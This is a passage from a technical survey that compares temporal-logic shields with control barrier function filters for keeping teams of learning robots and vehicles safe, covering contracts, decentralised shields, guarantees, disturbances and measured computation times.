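Adalat and colleagues also prove that the method can recover the best safe team policy if the library contains a contract that permits every action the policy takes. The theorem doesn't show that the library contains such a contract or that the bandit will find it. The safety guarantee assumes that the finite model is exact for the shield's purposes, and that each agent can work out its own list from the active contract and what it has observed.

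Mutual promises can let a shield allow more actions, as in one of the paper's six test tasks. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, heads for a goal behind the doors. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have an open way back. Without promises, it has to assume that the others will step off their plates, so a conservative shield forbids it to go through the doors. The contract makes the two holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

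In three of the six tasks, including this one, no set of shields that guards against every teammate action could enforce the rule. In the other three, such shields existed, but agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields. Agents using contracts earned almost as much reward as a method that trains and runs the team as a single agent with a shield.

The size of the library varied a great deal:

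| Task | Contracts examined | Certified | Certified with promises stricter than the team's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column of cars | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

For the pressure plates, the bandit had only one contract to choose from, so that result shows the value of the promise but doesn't test the search. Each setting had only three training runs. Excluding the time needed to build the library, training took about as long as with ordinary separate shields.

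The tests also had at most three learning agents. The program combines the full state of the environment with one automaton per agent, so the number of states still grows quickly as agents are added. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each agent a small model, but their proof requires the agents to be ordered.

### What the agents must observe and send

| Method | What the shield or agent observes | Messages at run time | Original guarantee |
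|---|---|---|---|
| Factored shields, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | States and proposed actions of all agents in the region | Between agents and their shield, and between shields at borders | Survives, given a safe default action |
| Dynamic shields, Xiao and colleagues | States and proposed actions of all agents in the group | Within each group, plus the positions needed to form groups | Limited to $k$ steps, and lost if the learned model is wrong |
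| Separate lists, Melcer and colleagues | A description of the situation that all agents share, such as relative positions | None | Survives |
| Ordered promises, Brorholt and colleagues | Each agent's own variables | None | Survives, given promises that can be put in order |
| Contracts, Adalat and colleagues | Enough for each agent to work out its own list | None after training, and only between episodes during it | Survives, given an exact finite model |

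Correct observations matter more when agents don't exchange messages. Suppose the two robots on either side of the free cell use separate lists, and robot 1 has the right of way. If robot 2 misjudges the distance by one cell, it may look up the list for a wider gap, which permits it to advance. Both robots then move into the free cell, as their lists allow, and collide.

Melcer and colleagues' method also excludes teams whose members see very different things, because the agents may have no shared description to look up. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses such teams, where each agent has only its own partial view.

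## Guarantees and assumptions compared

The safety proofs for barrier filters and temporal-logic shields use the same induction. Each method works with a set $V$ of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, and permits only actions that keep them in $V$. For a shield, $V$ is the winning region, which a program computes state by state. For a barrier filter, $V$ is the set where $h(x) \geq 0$, provided $h$ is a valid CBF. If the agents start in $V$, every permitted action leads to a state in $V$, where they again have a permitted action.

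One can even write a shield as a barrier filter. Let $h$ be 0 at every state in the winning region and −1 at every other state. The discrete CBF condition, $h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$, then requires the next state to lie in the winning region, which is what the shield checks. But this $h$ has no gradient for a QP to use, and constructing it requires solving the safety game first. In practice, the methods differ in how they find $V$ and in what must be true of the real robots for the proof to apply.

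A safety game finds the largest possible $V$ for its finite model, because it removes a state only when no strategy can keep the agents safe. The set defined by a barrier function is often smaller, because a designer usually derives it from a formula or from one evasive manoeuvre, and it leaves out states from which only another manoeuvre would work. However, a barrier filter can use exact positions, while a shield treats all positions in a cell alike.

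### The case λ = 1

For one type of barrier filter, Xu and colleagues identify an exact match with model predictive shielding. Their backup value $B_e$ is the smallest safety margin for constraint $e$ if all vehicles brake to a standstill. With $\lambda = 1$, their condition becomes

$$B_e(x_{k+1}) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } e,$$

so an action passes if full braking would still keep everyone safe after it. Model predictive shielding makes the same check. If both filters use the same model and the same braking manoeuvre, they accept exactly the same nominal actions.

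Model predictive shielding and the barrier filter differ in what they do with a rejected action. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked one, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and has 9.5 metres left beyond the required clearance. Its policy proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. After a step of 0.1 seconds, the car would have 8.5 metres left and need about 8.8 metres to stop, so both filters reject the proposal. Model predictive shielding brakes fully. The barrier filter chooses the closest action that passes, which is to accelerate at about 1 metre per second squared. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 limits how fast the backup value may fall, a restriction that model predictive shielding does not have.

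This match makes the barrier filter one of the backup-based filters, which all test an action by simulating a fixed manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues also relate the filter to contingency model-based control, a method for disc-shaped agents. It keeps two agents on opposite sides of a plane halfway between the positions where they would stop. For discs of equal size, the corner budgets reduce to this rule if $\lambda = 1$ and the agents have equal shares.

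A barrier filter is still not a temporal-logic shield, because neither side of the match uses a temporal-logic rule, an automaton that remembers past events, or a game in which the environment picks the worst reply. The shield's guarantee of minimal interference doesn't carry over either. A shield blocks an action only if, according to its model, no later behaviour could rule out a violation. The backup-based filters also block actions after which the car could have escaped by steering into a free lane, because their backup manoeuvre follows the route.

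### The methods side by side

| | Barrier filter | Temporal-logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Conditions on the current state, such as a minimum distance | Safety rules about sequences of events, including rules that need memory |
| States and actions | Continuous | Finite, or a grid laid over a continuous space |
| Model | Equations of motion and limits on the actions | A finite model containing every response the environment can make |
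| Randomness and disturbance | A margin for bounded disturbances, or a limit on probability | The worst modelled outcome, or a limit on probability |
| Between time steps | Safe in the continuous-time theorem; a filter that runs at intervals usually needs a margin | Outside the model, unless the designer builds it into the moves |
| Other agents | Must do their share or stay within assumed bounds | Must obey their own shields, or count as part of the environment |
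| Information at run time | Positions and velocities, often also neighbours' limits or routes | The current label or cell and the shield's internal state |
| Progress towards goals | No guarantee | No guarantee without a deadline |
| What voids the proof | No permitted action, a model error larger than the margin, or a neighbour that breaks its part | An event missing from the model, a wrong label, or a start outside the winning region |

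The entries describe the standard versions. Several methods already discussed move a system from one entry to another, usually by adding an assumption.

Garg and colleagues note that designers can compute an automata-based shield directly from the safety rule, whereas a barrier filter needs an expert to find a valid CBF. But the shield also requires someone to write a finite model that leaves nothing out, so it is harder to build than this comparison suggests. Melcer and colleagues found serious bugs in early versions of their model.

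Barrier functions suit rules about quantities. Garg and colleagues give the example of a rule that a team must not lose radio contact. The team forms a network in which any two agents within range of each other are linked. This network is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, is positive. For three robots linked in a row, this eigenvalue is 1, and it drops to 0 if either link breaks. A barrier function needs a smoother version, in which a link weakens gradually with distance. A shield can enforce the same rule, but only as precisely as its cells allow.

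The valve rule in the water-tank example is harder to enforce with a barrier. Whether the valve may move depends on when it last moved, which the water level doesn't show. A designer could add a timer to the state, but the timer jumps back to zero at every switch, and the usual proof needs $h$ to change smoothly. In a shield, the automaton's state records the time since the last switch.

**Disturbance.** Suppose an unknown disturbance can change each component of the motion by at most $C$. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, allow for it with one extra term, which for an ordinary barrier function gives

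$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\geq\; -\alpha(h(x)) + C\,\|\nabla h(x)\|_1 .$$

The last factor, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, is 2 in the corridor because the distance depends equally on both robots' positions. If the floor can make each robot drift at up to 0.1 metres per second, the permitted closing speed at $h = 1.5$ metres falls from 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second.

The same drift affects the finite model more. With one-metre cells and one-second steps, a robot drifts at most 0.1 metres per step. It may be at the edge of its cell, so the model has to include a move into the next cell. The model doesn't record that the robot has only just crossed the border, so it has to allow the drift to carry the robot across another whole cell on the next step. The modelled drift can therefore be ten times faster than the real drift. Smaller cells reduce this exaggeration. With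 0.1-metre cells, the modelled drift matches the real maximum of 0.1 metres per step, but the model has many more states.

Small errors often cause only small violations under a barrier filter. For example, Xu and colleagues' software treats an inequality as satisfied even if it fails by up to 0.4 millimetres. At $\lambda = 0.1$, such errors can lower the guaranteed margin by at most $0.4/0.1 = 4$ millimetres for a lane boundary, and by at most 8 millimetres for a pair of vehicles, because each vehicle adds its own error. The required clearances of 2 and 10 centimetres are large enough to cover both reductions.

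If a robot does something that a shield's finite model excludes, the shield's theorem puts no bound on what follows, however small the deviation. Koenighofer and colleagues advise designers of probabilistic shields to define a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. The CBF condition already includes a fallback because it requires $h$ to rise when $h$ is negative, but this helps only while the agents can carry out the required action.

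Both guarantees can fail to cover the time between checks. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. At the simulated speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, two oncoming cars get 2.8 metres closer in that time. Cars on crossing paths could clip each other's corners even if the checks before and after both pass. The shield for the six-cell corridor avoids a similar gap only because its rule explicitly forbids the robots to swap cells.

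**Progress.** A safe standstill satisfies most barrier functions and most safety rules, so neither method ensures that the agents arrive. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy for shields, in which the shield keeps a drone out of every state from which it could no longer reach its destination, for instance because its battery would run out. If the drone also keeps taking occasional random actions, it will eventually try every action the shield permits. Reaching the destination then depends on continued exploration, which designers normally switch off after training.

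### Uncooperative agents and late messages

Cai and colleagues argue that centralised shields are infeasible when some agents don't cooperate or when messages arrive late, and give this as a reason for using decentralised barriers.

A temporal-logic shield can account for uncooperative agents. The safety game used to build the shield already treats the environment as an opponent, and the designer can make the uncooperative agent part of that environment. Koenighofer and colleagues did this in a grid with two delivery drones. The learning agent controlled one drone, and the model assumed that the other was actively trying to hit it. The shielded drone never broke the safety rule, and it learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed.

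How well this works depends on how much room the agents have. If robot 2 in the six-cell corridor can move freely, it can drive robot 1 back to cell 1 and hit it there, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A barrier filter could not prevent the collision either. If the designer knows that robot 2 never enters cells 1 and 2, robot 1 can retreat there. Every state with robot 1 to the left of robot 2 is then in the winning region, because robot 1 can back away as fast as robot 2 advances.

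Cai and colleagues are right, however, about the case where an agent ignores the shield's corrections even though the designer expected it to obey them. The theorem for the centralised shield assumes that all agents carry out the corrected joint action, so it does not cover this case.

Temporal-logic shields are less tolerant of delay than control barrier functions. A centralised shield must receive every proposed action, check the combination and return its corrections within one step. If a message is late, an agent has to wait or act unchecked. A designer could include a known delay in the finite model, which would make the agents keep larger gaps, but the model cannot include a delay of unlimited length.

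This objection does not apply to decentralised shields, most of which appeared after Cai and colleagues raised it in 2021. The separate lists of Melcer and colleagues, the ordered promises of Brorholt and colleagues and the certified contracts of Adalat and colleagues need no messages while the trained agents are running, so a slow network cannot affect them. Each agent must still observe enough to look up its own permitted actions. Factored and dynamic shields do need messages, so delays can still affect them.

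Decentralised shields can fail when a teammate does not cooperate, because they rely on every agent following its own shield. If the lists give robot 1 the right of way and robot 2 advances anyway, they collide. If an agent steps off its pressure plate, the runner behind the door may be unable to get back. Ordered promises limit the damage, because each agent relies only on agents with lower numbers. In the column of cars, where numbering starts at the back, a car whose driver ignores the shield can ram the one ahead. The cars behind it keep their guarantee as long as the offending car moves in a way their models include.

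Cai and colleagues' barriers have the same weakness, since the cooperative kind assumes that the neighbour will brake and the non-cooperative kind covers only stationary objects. Each agent also needs its neighbours' accelerations, which may arrive late if the agents have to send them. The cooperative barrier contains the neighbour's maximum acceleration, although Cai and colleagues write that an agent need not completely know the dynamics of others. In an earlier example, two robots closing at 2 metres per second had to start braking 2.5 metres apart, because each could brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. If one of them can actually brake at only 0.2 metres per second squared, they should have started 3.4 metres apart.

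The barrier-function safety result also depends on an action satisfying the constraint and staying within the acceleration limits, but there is no proof that such an action exists when several constraints apply at once. A shield is constructed so that every state in the winning region of its finite model has a permitted action.

### Whether shielding gives only soft guarantees

Deng and colleagues state in their 2026 conference abstract that shielding, reward shaping and constrained optimisation provide only soft guarantees. In the introduction, they repeat this claim about reward shaping and constrained optimisation but do not mention shielding, and their experiments do not include a shield.

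An ordinary temporal-logic shield and a valid CBF both give hard guarantees that depend on conditions, whereas a soft constraint lets an algorithm trade violations against reward. The shield is proven to prevent every violation, provided that the finite model is complete and the agents start in the winning region. The CBF keeps the agents safe only if they move as its model predicts.

The claim does apply to some kinds of shield. Probabilistic shields allow a stated risk at each decision. The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues lost their guarantee once a neural network replaced the known model. The grid method for hybrid systems samples its transitions, so it may miss one. Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish absolute from probabilistic guarantees for this reason, but the abstract by Deng and colleagues does not.

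By the same standard, the method that Deng and colleagues propose is soft, because nothing checks the barrier condition when the agents act.

Garg and colleagues reach nearly the opposite verdict. Their overview rates both kinds of filter as safe in theory and in practice, but learned certificates and constrained MARL as safe in theory only. It counts a method as safe in practice if the assumptions behind its proof hold on real systems. The practical rating for filters is generous. In the dense traffic simulated by Xu and colleagues, one-step barrier filters often found no action that satisfied their constraints. A shield's guarantee depends on whether its finite model is complete, which computation on the model alone cannot establish.

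### Barrier functions for rules with deadlines

A temporal-logic rule doesn't always need a finite model. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals in continuous time. Its basic statements have the form $h(x) \geq 0$, and its operators carry time intervals. For example,

$$\mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}\,(p_1 - 5 \geq 0)$$

means that robot 1 reaches the 5-metre mark at some moment in the first ten seconds. Lindemann and Dimarogonas enforce such rules with a barrier function $b(x,t)$ that depends on time as well as on the state. They construct $b$ so that the agents satisfy the rule if $b$ never becomes negative.

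For a robot that starts at 0 metres, a suitable choice is $b = p_1 - 0.5\,t$. At ten seconds this equals $p_1 - 5$, so a nonnegative value means that the robot has arrived. The barrier condition now includes the change of $b$ with time:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\,\dot x + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \geq -\alpha(b), \qquad \text{here} \qquad u_1 - 0.5 \geq -\alpha\,b .$$

A barrier can require the robot to stay ahead of a line that moves along the corridor at 0.5 metres per second. If the robot is 1 metre ahead and $\alpha = 1$ per second, it may reverse at up to 0.5 metres per second. When it is on the line, it must drive forward at 0.5 metres per second or faster. This barrier therefore forces the robot to make progress, whereas an ordinary distance barrier always lets a velocity-controlled robot stand still.

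For an "always" rule, $b$ must not exceed $h$ at any time in the interval. An "until" rule uses two functions, one for the condition that must hold first and one for the event that ends the wait. To join several rules with "and", Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine their functions $b_1,\dots,b_p$ into

$$b = -\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln \sum_{l=1}^{p} e^{-\eta\, b_l} ,$$

a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest $b_l$. The price is a little extra caution. With two rules and $\eta = 10$, the result can be up to 0.07 below the true minimum. If both functions equal 0.05, the combined one is already slightly negative, although the agents satisfy both conditions. A larger $\eta$ reduces the gap. When the time interval of a rule ends, the method drops its function from the sum. This can only enlarge the permitted set, so the agents are still inside it.

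The method covers "always", "eventually" and "until" with time intervals, joined by "and", but it excludes "or" and temporal operators nested inside one another. The corridor rule "whenever one robot enters, the other stays out until the first has left" needs both, because "whenever" puts an "until" inside an "always" and an if-then statement is logically equivalent to an "or". A designer could replace the rule with a timetable in which robot 2 stays out for the first ten seconds and robot 1 has to be through by then. But the timetable fixes who goes first before the robots start, while a shield can let whichever robot arrives first go first.

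The proof also needs stronger assumptions about the robots. Each agent must have at least as many independent controls as state variables. Robots that take velocity commands meet this requirement, but robots that take acceleration commands don't, since their state includes a velocity for every position. The proof also assumes that actions have no limits. If robot 1 had to reach the 5-metre mark in four seconds, the line would move at 1.25 metres per second and the condition would require the robot to match that speed, although its top speed is 1 metre per second.

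This condition is harder to divide among agents than a distance condition. Suppose two robots share the rule that robot 2 must reach some point in time, and robot 2 is exactly on its moving line. The pair must make up 0.5 metres per second, and an equal split assigns 0.25 to robot 1. Robot 1 cannot affect robot 2's position, so it cannot satisfy its half of the condition. If it had a tiny influence, it would need an enormous action. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore make the shares depend on the state. The resulting control law jumps as the shares change, so the usual theorem for Lipschitz continuous controllers no longer applies. They instead prove safety using a more general notion of solution for discontinuous systems.

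The team must fall into separate groups, each with its own rule, and all members of a group must be able to communicate. No rule can link agents in different groups. For collision avoidance, Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest a secondary controller, whose effect the method treats as part of the agents' motion. The theorem guarantees that the groups satisfy their rules, but not that this controller prevents every collision. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) tested a decentralised law of this kind in simulation, and the 2021 paper adds an experiment with three robots that can drive in any direction. The controllers in both papers compute the agents' actions from the barrier function and use no learned policy.

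### Barrier functions for agents that cannot see everything

Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, approach shields from the other side. Their agents have finitely many states and actions, as in a shield's model, but cannot observe the state directly. The team pools its observations and computes a joint belief, which is a probability for every possible state. The belief varies continuously even though the states do not, so a barrier function can limit how it changes:

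$$h(b_{t+1}) - h(b_t) \geq -\alpha\big(h(b_t)\big),$$

where $b_t$ is now the belief at step $t$. Suppose a robot must be in a safe cell with a probability of at least 95%, so $h$ is that probability minus 0.95. If the probability is 97% and $\alpha$ halves its input, the next action may lower it to 96% but no further.

The method can combine conditions with "and" by taking the smallest $h$, with "or" by taking the largest, and with "not" by changing the sign. Because time is discrete, $h$ does not have to be differentiable, so the corners these operations create are not a problem. The combined conditions can describe which beliefs are safe but not the order of events. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) addresses temporal-logic rules for the same type of model.

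When used as a safety filter, the algorithm first tests the nominal joint action. If that action fails, the algorithm tests all the others and picks the safe one whose immediate reward is closest to that of the nominal action. A barrier filter usually picks the safe action closest to the nominal action itself, which can lead to a different choice because two very different actions may earn the same reward.

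Ahmadi and colleagues tested the filter in a detailed simulation with a drone and two ground robots searching for a sample. One ground robot, a Segway, had to collect the sample without entering impassable terrain, and the filter required a 95% probability of a passable cell at every move. The nominal policy took the Segway past dangerous terrain and succeeded in the simulation, where the robots moved exactly as commanded, but it did not meet the 95% requirement. With the filter, the Segway took a longer route along a wall and still reached the sample. This single mission shows that the filter can work, but it is not enough to estimate how often the robots would fail.

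The guarantee covers the belief, not the true state, so the Segway may enter a bad cell even if its belief never leaves the safe set. As with a probabilistic shield, the limit on risk applies to each move separately, so the risk accumulates over a mission.

Ahmadi and colleagues assume perfect communication and central decisions, so their method, like a centralised shield, is vulnerable to late messages. They do not prove that a permitted action always exists, and the algorithm has no fallback if every joint action fails the test. The belief after an action depends on what the robots observe next, but the algorithm as written evaluates every candidate action with the observation it already has, so its check doesn't cover all the observations that could follow.

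The barrier condition is presented as both necessary and sufficient for staying in the safe set, but it is slightly too strict to be necessary. It requires $\alpha(r) < r$, which forbids a step from $h = 1$ to exactly $h = 0$, even though a system that takes this step and then stays where it is never leaves the safe set. Allowing $\alpha(r) = r$, the case $\lambda = 1$, fixes this.

Shields can also handle partial observation. Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing an exact shield is hard and sometimes impossible, but that a program may still find a conservative one, which permits only some of the safe actions. If such a shield permits an action only when it is safe in every state the team might be in, the guarantee holds for the true state. The Segway would then have to avoid every cell that might be impassable, however small the probability, and might never reach the sample.

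## Computational cost and measured performance

A safety filter uses computing time before deployment and at every step. A temporal-logic shield needs most of its computation before deployment, when a program solves the safety game. At each step, the shield only looks up which actions are permitted. A hand-designed barrier filter needs little computation in advance, although someone has to find a valid function $h$. It then solves a quadratic program (QP) at every step. A learned barrier adds training before deployment and a network evaluation at each step.

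Computing a shield can safely take hours, but a filter that runs every 100 milliseconds must produce its answer within that time, or the agents act late or unchecked.

### How the counts grow

On a 10 by 10 grid where each agent has five actions, $n$ agents have $100^n$ joint states and $5^n$ joint actions. A barrier filter for the same team has $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise constraints.

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions | Pair constraints |
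|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 6 |
| 20 | $10^{40}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 190 |

To solve the safety game, the program has to check every joint action in every joint state, or $500^n$ combinations for $n$ agents. At ten million checks per second, one pass would take 0.025 seconds for two agents, 1.7 hours for four and about 50 years for six.

The finished shield also has to fit in memory. At one bit per combination, the table for two agents takes up 31 kilobytes, the table for four takes 7.8 gigabytes, and the table for six would take about two million gigabytes. Looking up an entry is fast whatever the size of the table, as long as the table exists. (Shields that work directly with real numbers, such as the one Corsi and colleagues used, have no such table and add far more computing time at each step.)

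The QP grows much more slowly because the filter evaluates its constraints only in the current state. However, the comparison favors the barrier filter. The program goes through all the states, which also proves that the shield will always have a permitted action, while the 190 constraints do not prove this for the filter. The proof is easy for velocity-controlled robots, since they can stand still, but for most other machines it takes extra work that the count leaves out.

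### What locality saves

Few agents are close enough to collide at any moment, and both methods can exploit this.

A shield against collisions between agents can record only their relative positions, not their locations on the grid. Along an axis of ten cells, $n$ agents have $10^n - 9^n$ distinct arrangements if shifting the whole group doesn't count as a change. Squaring this for the two axes gives 361 arrangements for two agents and 11.8 million for four. Using relative positions therefore reduces the number of arrangements by a factor of 28 for two agents but only 8.5 for four, and the number still grows exponentially. Melcer and colleagues used relative positions, which also allowed them to use one shield on all four of their maps.

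Factored shields, which each cover one region, reduce computation further. For example, the grid can be divided into four blocks of 5 by 5 cells, with each shield admitting at most two agents. An agent is then in one of 25 cells or outside the block, and it has seven possible actions, because the method of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adds requests to join and leave. Each shield has to cover $26^2 \times 7^2$, or about 33,000, combinations of positions and actions, compared with 62.5 billion for one shield that covers four agents on the whole grid. If all four agents may enter the same block, the number per shield rises to 1.1 billion.

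The reduction in computation is largest when each agent's shield covers only what that agent observes. In the column of ten cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied, a car observes two speeds and one distance. This gives about 51,000 safe states when speeds are counted in steps of 2 metres per second and distances in whole metres. The whole column, with ten speeds and nine distances, has more than $10^{32}$ safe states.

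For a barrier filter, locality removes constraints. If each of 20 agents has at most four neighbours, at most 40 of the 190 pairs matter, and no agent has to handle more than four of them. Xu and colleagues work out who counts as a neighbour from the distance a vehicle can still travel before it stops,

$$R(v) = v\,\Delta t + 2\hat v\,\Delta t + \frac{\hat v^2}{2b}, \qquad \hat v = v + a_{\max}\Delta t,$$

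where $b$ is the strongest braking, $a_{\max}$ the strongest acceleration and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. Two vehicles are neighbours if the distance between their centres is at most the sum of these distances plus an allowance for their size and clearance. With the limits in the tests, two cars at the speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour are neighbours up to 47 metres apart. At 18 kilometres per hour, the distance is only 13 metres. Dense traffic is slow, so the number of neighbours levels off as the road fills up. With 30 to 50 vehicles on the roundabout, the vehicle with the most neighbours had between 9 and 12.

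Neither method gains much if all the agents gather in one place. Each extra neighbour then adds constraints to the barrier function's quadratic program, but multiplies the size of the safety game used to compute a shield.

### How long shields take to compute

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed their shields with a two-minute limit on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The centralised computation failed with more than two agents.

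Melcer and colleagues took about five minutes to compute their centralised grid shield on an M1 MacBook Pro. Dividing the shield between the agents took much less time, and that time grows only in proportion to the number of situations in the centralised shield.

The five minutes spent computing the shield is short compared with the total training time. Each of the 240 training runs on the grid also took about five minutes, on one core of a server processor. Two thirds of these runs used a shield, and the team computed the shield they were all based on only once. In the test with momentum, a single training run took about eight hours on three threads.

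Brorholt and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much computation time decentralisation saves, because they computed both centralised and separate shields for the same task. They stopped the centralised computation for three cars after 12 hours, when its rate of progress implied that it would have needed more than 16 days. Lowering the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres reduced the number of combinations of the two distances to about a sixteenth, and the centralised computation then took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields.

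These times depend on the computer, the software and the task, so they are not a valid basis for ranking the three approaches. They also exclude the time a person spends writing and debugging the finite model.

### How long a barrier filter takes at each step

Xu and colleagues timed their backup-horizon CBF, the filter whose horizon extends until every vehicle has braked to a standstill, on the simulated roundabout with 2 to 50 vehicles. They used an Apple M2 Max and averaged the times over 500 steps for each number of vehicles. The filter had to finish within the 100-millisecond control period.

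The centralised version exceeded that limit with 20 or more vehicles. The decentralised version's average time rose only from 3.3 milliseconds with 2 vehicles to 8.0 with 50. With 18 or more vehicles, 95% of its steps took at most about 14 milliseconds.

Solving the QPs took at most 0.2 milliseconds of this, so a faster QP solver would hardly speed up this filter. Nearly all the rest went into setting up the constraints and checking the result exactly. A vehicle has to keep four corners within their budget at every predicted step after the first. If the traffic moves at 10 metres per second, the prediction has 19 steps, so each neighbour adds $4 \times 18 = 72$ inequalities.

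The decentralised times are estimates for a team in which every vehicle has its own processor. They include the preparation that all vehicles share and the longest time any one vehicle takes to solve its own problem, but exclude communication time. An ordinary car computer may also be slower than an M2 Max, although the filter could run at a seventh of the measured speed and still finish in time on most steps.

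An average computation time, or a 95% limit on it, doesn't guarantee that every step meets the deadline. Under a backup-based filter, a vehicle whose computation is late can brake for one step without losing the safety guarantee, because it needs only its own state and route to work out how to brake. A one-step barrier filter generally has no such fallback.

Gadipudi and colleagues timed a simpler joint QP for robots with acceleration commands, on one thread of an unspecified processor. Solving it took 0.3 milliseconds for 3 agents and 16.9 milliseconds for 20, which is about a third of the 50-millisecond control period. The time increased roughly with the square of the number of agents. If that trend continued, solving the QP would take the full control period at about 34 agents.

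The filter for 20 agents and two obstacles needs far fewer constraints than the backup-horizon CBF. It has 190 constraints for pairs of agents, 40 for obstacles and 80 for walls, or 310 in total. A centralised backup-horizon filter for 16 vehicles at 10 metres per second has 120 pairs and 32 lane boundaries, each with 18 inequalities, or 2,736 in total. The larger number of constraints is one reason the backup-horizon filter was slower even with fewer agents, along with differences in hardware and software.

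### Moving the cost into training

In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, a distilled policy, trained to imitate the filter, takes 0.6 milliseconds per agent at any team size. The filter's joint QP takes 16.9 milliseconds for 20 agents and 0.3 for three. Removing the filter saves only the QP time, because the QP corrects what a policy proposes and the agents need a policy either way. The 28-fold difference between 16.9 and 0.6 milliseconds therefore doesn't measure the speed-up, and in a small team the filter takes less time than the policy. The stronger reason for removing the filter is that the agents no longer have to send their states and proposed actions to a central computer. The 16.9 milliseconds don't include the time for this communication.

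The saving at run time requires extra computation in training. For distillation, the algorithm solves 256 QPs at each update and makes two updates per environment step. If a computer solves the QPs one after another, at the 0.4 milliseconds each that Gadipudi and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper, this takes about 0.2 seconds per step, or 17 hours over the 300,000 steps of training with three agents. Filtering every sampled next action as well would take about 3 seconds per step, or more than ten days over the same training.

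Keeping a filter in the training loop costs less than this, because the filter corrects only the actions that the agents execute. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each policy for 204,800 simulated steps. At 12.6 milliseconds per step, the average for their filter in heavy use, the filter adds about 43 minutes if the steps run one after another and each vehicle has its own processor. Training also reduced the work left for the filter. Before fine-tuning, vehicles fell back on full braking 3.1 times per 1,000 agent-steps, and afterwards 0.23 times. (An agent-step is one control step of one vehicle.)

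A learned barrier also shifts computation into training. If the designer wants a guarantee, formally verifying the barrier adds further computation, which grows much like the computation needed to solve a shield's safety game.

### Braking fully or correcting a little

The most closely controlled comparison of filter types comes from Xu and colleagues' traffic simulations. Model predictive shielding replaces an unsafe action with full braking, while the backup-horizon CBF projects it onto the set of safe actions. Both were tested with the same model, braking manoeuvre and ten collision-prone policies. The table also includes the other variants that avoided all collisions.

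| Filter | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 |
| Backup-horizon CBF | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 |
| The same, centralised | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 |
| The same, with rounded vehicle shapes | 6.9 | 1.20 | 9.0 |
| The same, with an equal split | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 |
| Backup CBF with fixed horizon and equal split | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 |

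On average, a vehicle braked fully about once every 1.5 seconds under model predictive shielding and about once every 30 seconds under the backup-horizon CBF. This 20-fold difference overstates how much less the CBF interferes, because it counts only full braking. Every correction under model predictive shielding is a fallback to full braking, and these corrections changed 6.6% of actions. In a separate test with the same policies, the backup-horizon CBF changed about twice that share, 13.7%, nearly all without a fallback and usually by less than full braking.

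More frequent braking hardly reduced the number of vehicles that reached their exits. One step of full braking lowers a car's speed by only 0.6 metres per second, which the car can regain in two steps. Passengers would probably notice the extra braking more than traffic planners would, but the tests didn't measure how much more, because the comparison of jerk with human drivers covered only the backup-horizon CBF. Projection saved no computing time, since both filters have to predict and check the same manoeuvres.

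The other rows show how the parts of the filter affect its performance. Replacing exact rectangles with rounded shapes saved 3.6 milliseconds but doubled the fallbacks. A one-step filter with exact shapes took 8.0 milliseconds. Looking ahead to a standstill added 4.6 milliseconds and eliminated the collisions. The centralised filter took more than six times as long as the decentralised one and fell back more often. When a pair of vehicles fails the final check, the centralised filter makes both brake, whereas in the decentralised filter each vehicle can only switch itself to braking.

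The backup-horizon CBF's developers ran this comparison themselves, in simulation, although they gave all the filters the same QP solver. It tested action replacement against projection, so the 65.7 fallbacks do not show how often a temporal-logic shield would intervene.

Research on this choice began with single agents. A 2023 journal survey by Krasowski and colleagues included a benchmark of masking, replacement and projection. The results don't carry over directly to teams, because in a single-agent test a correction never depends on a teammate's action and the filter doesn't have to be divided among agents.

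Dividing a shield among agents can reduce performance as little as dividing a barrier filter does. In the momentum test of Melcer and colleagues, the centralised shield permitted an average of 21.67 of 25 joint actions, and the divided shield permitted 20.81. When agents could observe velocities as well as positions, they earned the same reward with either shield, 91.6 from fixed starting positions and 94.6 from random ones. Agents without a shield earned about one point less and broke the safety rule about three times in 100 episodes.

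### A fair test of barrier filters against shields

Xiao and colleagues compared a shield that checked only $k$ steps ahead with a barrier filter whose constraints had not been proven to be always satisfiable, so their results do not show how an ordinary temporal-logic shield would perform against a valid CBF.

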